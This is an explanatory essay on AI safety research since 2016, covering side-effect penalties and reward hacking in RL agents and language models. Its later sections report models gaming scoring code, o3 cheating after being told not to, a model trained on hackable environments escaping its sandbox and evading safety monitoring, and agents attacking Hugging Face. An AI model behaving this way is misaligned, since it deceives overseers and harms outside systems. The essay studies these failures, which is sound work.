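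In other writing, he went further and made a forecast about advanced AI. He called powerful AI "prosaic" if people might build it without any fundamentally new ideas, and he thought a superhuman system of this kind would most likely learn through RL, because other approaches would need new ideas to exceed human performance. The forecast applies only if existing methods turn out to be enough.

In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) put the same assumption into mock program code. The line "from capabilities import RL" loads RL as if it were a finished component, and the next line starts to define a "hopefully_aligned_agent" that takes an expert as input. The expert first trains a weak RL agent, then the two work together, thinking for longer to make better decisions, and the process repeats. Christiano named producing a reward function as the key challenge. His list of unsolved problems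 included robust learning and semi-supervised learning, which correspond closely to distributional shift and scalable oversight.

### MIRI's agenda of the same year

Amodei and colleagues had contrasted their approach with MIRI's more philosophical work, so MIRI is a useful comparison. If MIRI also assumed that AI systems would be agents, the assumption was not limited to people at Google and OpenAI.

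*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) surveyed eight research areas and named two main obstacles to alignment: specifying the right objective, and designing systems that avoid unintended consequences even when the objective doesn't perfectly match the designers' intentions. The first open problem in its abstract is how to train "reinforcement learners" to act in ways that intelligent overseers can meaningfully assess, which is close to the problem of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

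MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk about the same agenda, stated three assumptions. The first was that future systems would in many ways resemble more powerful versions of existing ones and would probably rely on something like deep learning. The second was that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and the third was that it would be a good idea to build AGI that carries out particular tasks. The speaker was not confident that all three were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. Amodei and colleagues stated no such assumptions about AGI, so MIRI, supposedly the more abstract group, was more open in this respect.

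The two groups were in contact, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Jessica Taylor for helpful discussions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Christiano had the impression, which he called unconfirmed, that most people at MIRI thought "we are probably doomed" if the RL of the day was all there was. He read MIRI's broader research agenda as an effort to make unsupervised learning work for specifying goals. If he was right, MIRI's researchers expected machines that pursue objectives but hoped for something better than RL. The two agendas therefore most clearly share the older idea of a system with an objective, which RL gave researchers a standard way to express mathematically.

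*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites both agendas among the works it builds on, and it also frames the problem of getting agents to follow a user's intentions in RL terms. This is weak evidence about why the 2016 authors used RL, since the 2018 authors had read their paper.

### Amodei's later account

By 2022 Amodei was running Anthropic, an AI company he had co-founded, and studying large language models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that existing models had some of the properties that worried him about future ones: they were open-ended, more capable than people in some narrow ways, and hard to predict. He thought this had become true in the last couple of years and "maybe wasn't even true five years ago". If so, researchers in 2016 had no such general system to study, and an agent in a game was one of the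 better substitutes. His switch to language models once they became available is also what we would expect if the paper used agents for convenience.

This account deserves less weight than what he said in 2016 and 2017, because the head of a language-model company has reason to remember his earlier work as a step towards the company. The two mostly agree, though. He consistently argued for experiments on the systems that existed at the time, and in both 2017 and 2022 he acknowledged that future systems might be very different. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had never quite understood where "prosaic" alignment was supposed to end, because engineers can combine a neural network with a reasoning system or let it use outside tools.

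He had, however, become more confident about where AI was heading. In 2022 he bet that language models, "particularly with things like RL" on top of them, would need little change to do more and more things. His forecast still included RL, but as an addition to a model that had learned mainly by predicting text.

### Different reasons for different problems

Safe exploration concerns systems that act while they learn, and most of the existing research on it was about RL, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could not have discussed the problem without RL.

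The concerns about side effects and reward hacking came mostly from an earlier picture of AI as a maximiser, and convenience then influenced the design of the experiments. Amodei and colleagues also noted that RL agents were already finding and exploiting glitches to win video games, so RL offered real cases of reward hacking, which researchers had mostly studied in theory.

Scalable oversight reflects Christiano's thinking more than anyone else's. Feedback was its central difficulty because he was cautious about what machines would understand. The first tests used pole-balancing and Atari games because the simulator readily supplied the true rewards.

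The discussion of distributional shift grew out of Amodei's experience with speech and out of statistical methods, including Steinhardt's work on estimating a model's error rate without labelled data. RL comes in towards the end, with an agent that seeks out information it lacks. Belief in RL's promise probably did play a part here, since the authors called this an exciting challenge for the next generation of RL systems.

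Neither Amodei nor Christiano is on record as holding the strong version of the belief, that advanced AI would be an RL agent. Christiano came closer with his conditional forecast about prosaic AI, and his work also depended more on the assumption. If unsupervised learning had given machines reliable human concepts, he would have had to rethink his approach to control, which is why he recommended watching unsupervised learning's progress. Amodei, who had started with speech recognisers, would mainly have needed new test environments.

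## Can an agent be trained to avoid side effects?

An agent can cause side effects even when it learns correctly. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. The path through a vase takes four steps, for a return of 6, and the detour takes six steps, for a return of 4. The robot will break the vase to gain the extra 2 points unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it. It will likewise damage anything else the reward leaves out if doing so increases its return.

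Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to look for a general remedy. Side effects are often alike across very different tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job. And they are probably harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A general remedy would subtract something for any change the agent causes:

total reward = task reward − β × impact

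The number β sets the weight of the penalty for impact. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains that the penalty should outweigh the small gain from taking a path that breaks a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The difficulty is defining impact.

### The 2016 remedies and their flaws

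The simplest way to define side effects is as the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues called penalizing this distance "very naive" because the agent would resist all change, including change caused by nature or other people. If someone moved a chair, the agent would have a reason to put it back.

It is better to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if the agent had been passive, for instance if a robot had stood still. This leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. But stopping isn't always passive, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting instead from a policy known to be safe but inefficient, and improving on it. Either comparison also depends on how the designer represents the world. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing.

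The agent could also learn the penalty for side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over furniture, so training on many tasks could separate the side effects to avoid in all of them from the goal of each. Amodei and colleagues named no particular flaw in this idea, though the agent would need varied tasks to learn from.

Another proposal was to penalise influence, so that a robot would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment, the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can carry into the future state of the world. Empowerment measures precision of control rather than size of effect. A button that cuts off power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or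 not. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes affect nothing. Penalising empowerment could even lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

The designer could also leave the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. The agent would then avoid large effects, but the designer would still have to specify what counts as no change. Amodei and colleagues would have preferred an agent that understood the interests of the people around it, since a side effect that everyone likes does no harm. They thought practical systems of that kind were a long way off.

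### What to compare the agent's results with

Later researchers mostly developed the comparison with a passive agent. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind divided an impact penalty into a baseline, which is the state to compare the present with, and a measure of how far the present differs from it. They tested combinations of the two in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and found that a poor baseline could create new kinds of bad behaviour.

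| Baseline | What the world would be like | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was before the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | As if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes what its task achieved |
| Stepwise inaction | As if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent neglects delayed effects of earlier actions |

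In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, while the agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent that tries to preserve that state takes the dish off the belt.

In another environment, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so with an inaction baseline the intact vase counts as an impact, and the agent is penalized at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues called this offsetting.

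*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for each action once, when it takes that action, so it gains nothing by reversing the action later.

For the measure of difference, an obvious choice is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

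penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(present, s), 0)

R(x, s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from x to s, and 0 if it can't get there. A world of two vases, each either whole or broken, has four states. If γ is 1, so that only whether the agent can reach a state matters, breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for 0.75. If the delivery robot's world has one vase and the robot receives this penalty once, it takes the detour only if β exceeds 4.

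Relative reachability therefore penalizes large damage more than small damage, but not in proportion. By the same arithmetic, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is slightly less than 1, which is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value most, which might help.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in a world from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds suite, in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The simple measure failed with every baseline, because even the careful route prevents a return to the exact starting state. Relative reachability succeeded with all of them. But it requires comparing every pair of states, and the experiments used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The researchers acknowledged that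 the exact method wasn't practical beyond gridworlds.

### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner and colleagues measured impact by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to earn from that function after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing:

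penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

This penalty is first divided by the total the agent could earn if it began by doing nothing. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the result, where λ has the same role as β.

The argument for AUP is that real damage interferes with many goals at once. A robot that breaks factory equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, including the kind its designer wanted but described badly. If the equipment survives, the designer can correct the reward function and try again. Turner and colleagues found that five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing a box into a corner, although none was designed to describe that side effect.

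The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that prevents people from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. In one gridworld, the run ended after two steps unless the agent disabled an off-switch. Comparing the agent's action with a single step of inaction gave too small a penalty to prevent this. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and waiting a step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable it on the next step. The penalty is only 1. When Turner and colleagues had the agent compare the results of several further steps of inaction, it did not disable the switch.

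This version of AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two, the off-switch and the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues attributed the failures to those design choices and expected relative reachability to pass with the choices they had made for AUP. The revised experiments by Krakovna and colleagues partly support this, since both measures did well on the sushi, vase and box worlds with the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also pointed out that an agent penalised for gains may avoid improvements that people want.

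### A harder test

Most of these worlds had one side effect that the researchers had put there. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wanted a test that a method couldn't pass by being fitted to a particular trap. They built SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, where small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating patterns in blue areas or removing red cells, but nearby green patterns earn it nothing. The side-effect score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted researchers to use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than avoid side effects in general.

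They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and described the results as "performant but not safe". Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but further progress on the task did not make the agents safer. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped somewhat in static worlds. In worlds with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, an agent with this penalty would destroy the spawners to prevent them from changing anything, much as the 2016 paper had warned.

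Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on SafeLife. Random reward functions would have taken far too long to learn in a world with billions of states. So they let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each view of the world into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. It had no intended meaning. They compared the results with those of a PPO agent that had no penalty:

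| SafeLife task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns in a still world (easy) | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns from a still world (easy) | About equal | About 75% |
| Create patterns in a still world with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns among spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive, because the simple penalty usually earned no reward among spawners. In the still worlds, however, the simple penalty often prevented more damage than AUP, though it gave up some reward. AUP's results also varied, and in a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects rather than 28%. In that set, even AUP's worst settings beat PPO when every run took place in a new level, so its advantage wasn't limited to a few familiar levels. Using four or eight auxiliary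 rewards worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) returned to the 2016 idea of learning the penalty. It used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could carry over to other tasks. This approach is useful if the signal is available, but it drops the restriction that Wainwright and Eckersley put on their score.

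### Future tasks and the problem of offsetting

Relative reachability and AUP worked reasonably well in small worlds, but their formulas were somewhat improvised. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from one reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. The paper's agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete an unknown next task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all are equally likely.

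On its own, this reward led the agent to take the customer's sushi, because a future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary second agent that had done nothing. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the imaginary one needs m, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number. An agent that could finish in three steps, but would have been five steps away if it had done nothing, gets γ⁵, so it gains nothing from being closer. After the point when the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, tasks that need the sushi are worth nothing, whatever the agent does.

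Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without randomness, this removes the agent's incentive to interfere. Randomness is harder to handle. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent shouldn't interfere when the visitor is going to knock it over, and shouldn't break the vase itself the rest of the time. The agent would need to know which case it was in, and they saw no clear way to arrange that outside a simulator.

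In the worlds small enough for exact calculation, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. Exact calculation needed too much memory in the largest world, which had three coins to collect and three boxes in the way, so the agent used a neural-network approximation there. It caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

The 2020 paper also reversed its authors' earlier advice about baselines. Suppose an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline already includes the breakage and the agent has no incentive to close the door. Closing the door is a form of offsetting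 that people want, but the stepwise baseline rules out both good and bad offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. To keep the agent from returning the rescued vase to the belt, they suggested rewarding it for as long as the vase was intact, and not just for lifting it off. The designer must then specify what the task should achieve, which is reasonable because an impact penalty is meant to spare designers from listing everything an agent should *not* do. But the researchers left open how to choose the default behaviour. Doing nothing is a poor default for a car on a winding road, because the car would crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car then receives no penalty, since the coffee would have spilled anyway.

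### Why the research stayed small

A few people did much of this work. The DeepMind researchers thanked Turner and Wainwright for their help, Wainwright and Eckersley thanked Krakovna and Turner, and Turner and colleagues thanked Krakovna and Wainwright. Such a group can move quickly, and these researchers readily adopted and criticised one another's ideas. But because they worked so closely, their results don't independently confirm one another.

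The methods also depended on conditions that are rare outside simulators. The exact form of relative reachability needs a complete set of states and a model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. AUP on SafeLife needed neither, but it did need extra training to learn the auxiliary values and an action that amounts to doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also noted that an agent might have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

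"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested another reason in 2016 why few people may have studied side effects, which is that they are much more likely in complex environments. Worlds simple enough for exact methods were also simple enough for a designer to list by hand the things an agent should not break, such as vases. Language models probably reduced demand for these methods further, since a developer can tell a model in ordinary words to leave other people's files alone. The model may not do so reliably, though, and Christiano had advised against counting on machines to share human concepts.

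*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes AUP in a study of another risk, that agents will gain power over their surroundings. The 2016 proposal to penalise influence addresses a similar concern.

### Penalties for software agents

A language-model agent that edits code or operates a computer has many chances to cause side effects, such as deleting files its task didn't mention. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP to such agents. It replaced the auxiliary values, which are impractical to compute for these agents, with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model or a simple rule that checks for danger. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The system then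 picks the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty, so the agent doesn't need to be retrained.

The weight on the penalty changes with experience. Suppose the operator will accept harm from 5% of actions. Each harmful action raises the weight by 0.95 of a fixed step, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05 of that step. One harmful action therefore raises the weight as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, which holds the long-run rate of harm near 5%. Overman and Bayati report harm rates close to the targets in a modified version of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that track unethical choices. In the software test, the weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned.

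Impact penalties can work with language-model agents, at least in experiments. Developers can also take more direct measures, such as instructing the agent to avoid certain actions, denying it permission to take them, or requiring a person to approve them. Instructions work only if the model understands and follows them. Permissions require someone to anticipate what could go wrong, which is why Turner and colleagues objected to fixed constraints. Human approval can catch problems nobody anticipated, but it takes people's time at every risky step.

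In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues considered human oversight as an alternative. They doubted that an agent would learn a general rule from it and expected a built-in penalty to be more robust, though they thought the two could work together. Overman and Bayati's system combines them, because its cautious alternative can be handing the decision to someone else.

It also has the baseline problem. Its guarantee holds only if the cautious alternative is safe, and stopping halfway through moving a database may be no safer than stopping with a heavy box in the air. The guarantee also covers only the average rate of harm that is detected afterwards. That may be enough for small, reversible mistakes, but a lower rate of deletions later does little for an operator who has just lost the only copy of a file.

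## Did reward hacking carry over from games to language models?

Research on side effects mostly stayed in small simulated worlds, but reward hacking was easier to find because it kept turning up in systems that people were training for other purposes, first in games and later in language models. Amodei and colleagues had expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They also listed its causes, so it is possible to check whether an agent steering a boat in a video game and a language model that cheats on a programming test have the same fault.

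### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues described six ways in which the problem can arise:

- The agent sees only part of its goal. The task is a clean office, but the robot's reward depends on what its camera shows. In theory, a designer can always write an equivalent reward in terms of what the robot sees and does, but it often depends on long chains of events and is too hard to use.
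- The system is complicated. Longer programs have more bugs, and an agent with more strategies has more ways to reach one. In principle, an agent can run arbitrary code from inside the game *Super Mario World*.
- The reward refers to an abstract idea, such as tidiness. A neural network may have to learn that idea, and neural networks give badly wrong answers on some unusual inputs.
- The designer picks a measure that tracks the goal only until an agent optimises it, an effect that economists call Goodhart's law. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.
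- The measure feeds on itself, as when an advertisement's popularity earns it larger type and so more clicks.
- Something inside the environment computes the reward. An agent with enough freedom can tamper with that sensor or circuit, and if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

These causes overlap. Amodei and colleagues treated feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, and a designer often uses an imperfect measure because the agent can't observe the real goal. They also warned that an agent that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it.

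"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed ten defences against reward hacking, which it described as preliminary. Four would make the reward harder to exploit. A designer could combine several rewards, cap the total, train the reward function to resist trick inputs, or make the reward function itself an agent that searches for situations the original agent rates highly but a person would rate poorly. Each of these has gaps. For example, a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

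Another four proposals would separate the agent from its reward. Engineers could verify the code and run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They could hide from the agent how its reward is generated, or make it indifferent to certain variables, such as the reward function. They could also train the reward function in advance and freeze it, although a frozen reward function can't learn from later mistakes.

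The last two proposals are to reward an agent that plans ahead based on the future it expects, and to set trip wires. Under the first, a plan to overwrite the reward function would score badly before the agent carried it out. Trip wires are deliberate weaknesses that designers monitor to detect reward hacking, but a capable agent might recognise one, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

### The boat race

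*CoastRunners* is a boat-racing game that OpenAI ran on its Universe platform. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

Six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed its five problems, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, coming back each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

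A hypothetical example shows why the agent preferred circling. Suppose that finishing earns 1,000 points and ends the run, while circling earns 6 points a second. After about 167 seconds, circling has earned more. Doubling the reward for finishing only raises that time to about 333 seconds, so the agent would still score higher by circling in a ten-minute run.

Google DeepMind (2020) explained the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that, ignoring discounting, the agent gains reward for moving to a better position and loses the same amount for moving back. A boat rewarded this way for its position on the course would gain nothing by going in a circle.

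That repair works because position on a course is easy to measure. Clark and Amodei wanted remedies that would also work for goals that are harder to measure. The agent could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its attempts, or train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. But they warned that a neural network that learned the reward might give high values to situations that match no real goal.

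### Do stronger agents cheat more?

The boat race was a single anecdote. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper. The three researchers wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *River Raid*. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered too small an area. For each proxy, they also defined a "true" reward, which they used only to judge the results.

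In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars trying to join a busy highway. The true goal includes short journeys, but the agent is rewarded for a proxy, high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. For example, suppose ten cars all travel at 50 km/h if one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the other nine travel at 60, the average rises to 54, but the stopped car's driver never arrives.

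Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to less true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Such jumps are a problem for safety testing, because trials on smaller agents give little warning of them. The proxies weren't obviously bad, since the correlation between proxy and true reward was negative in only one of the four settings where the researchers checked it, the highway one.

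The results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, a result that a richer patient would consider a success. In four of the nine cases, larger networks did no harm.

The researchers tried to detect the faulty agents by comparing their behaviour with a trusted agent's. Guessing would score 50%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

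### Over-optimising a learned reward

Language models often receive their reward from another neural network. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to raise its score from that model. This method uses an abstract reward, one of the six sources of reward hacking listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and often a reward function trained in advance, one of the paper's ten defences.

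In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Schulman also co-wrote the 2016 list. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold score changed.

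They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The curves were close to these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reverses it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

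| Number of answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | About 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | About 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | About 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | About 4 | 0 |

With these values, picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

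Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in quality. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For the gold score to fall, either the errors must have a more unusual distribution or the optimisation must be finding answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

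Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one but didn't over-optimise more, which seems to conflict with what Pan and colleagues found. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model and compared them at the same distance d. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers, a common practice, had much the same effect as stopping early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

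The study's main limitation is that its gold model was a network of the same family as the proxies. The experiment therefore measured the gap between two networks, which may differ from the gap between a network and a person.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and found that the same RL formula fitted well when GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality. The effect of more data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't identify an explicit law for the number of comparisons. Developers would need one to know how much over-optimisation they could prevent by collecting more comparisons.

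### Models that can recognise the cheating

Developers also train language models with RL on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses similar tasks to measure what models can do on their own. Most of the examples of reward hacking in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

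METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, occurring in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR attributed the difference mainly to RE-Bench tasks letting the model see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates may be higher, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

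The boat agent had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that it was failing at one. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match the user's intention. The "no" answers show that a model can classify its behaviour correctly when asked, but not that it considered the matter before acting. METR also had some evidence on that point. OpenAI ran METR's automated classifier on o3's reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries, and the flagged passages that METR checked contained reasoning about how to cheat.

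Telling o3 not to cheat on one task made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledged that o3 might have realised the scenario was contrived. People who tried METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

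*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted METR's test and several others to compare five models. It found that o3 cheated most, often after being told not to, but the results were sensitive to changes in the scenarios. A model's rate of cheating on one set of tasks therefore does not reliably predict its rate on another.

Since a model can recognise many of its own exploits, a developer might use a second model to detect cheating and penalise it in training. METR warned against relying on this, citing OpenAI's finding that such training sometimes leads a model to cheat in ways that are harder for the monitor to detect. The monitor becomes part of the reward, so the model can learn to exploit it too. METR thought it might be more robust to use the monitor to find each exploit and then fix the scoring function.

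### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

METR considered most of the cheating it had seen fairly harmless in itself, but worried more about what a model might learn from being rewarded for cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested this at Anthropic by training a large model with RL in 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. All 80 were production environments, the kind developers use to train real models. They presented the result as a plausible picture of a training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent reward hacking.

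The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in tests outside its training. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. After the training, the model was also willing to tamper with its reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

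The model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. This is close to what one would expect from the 2016 picture of an agent maximising its reward, although it is disputed whether trained systems in general pursue reward. Ordinary tests of such a model's behaviour may therefore not reveal the problem.

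Qi and colleagues tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent real incidents. Their caution seems right, because comparing the model with its earlier version can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of so much extra RL, and because the researchers had chosen the environments for their faults.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented of these incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have been isolated gained access to the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named the agents' attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause, and illustrated reward hacking with the boat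 race from a decade earlier.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

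The test was part of the cause. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of these unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible, so an agent could pass them only by cheating.

The agents also put great effort into satisfying a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. Most of those involved already had the answer their task required, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they could have passed. OpenAI concluded that this didn't improve their scores. The boat, by contrast, earned points on every lap it circled.

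OpenAI's technical report traced some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the models in the incident.

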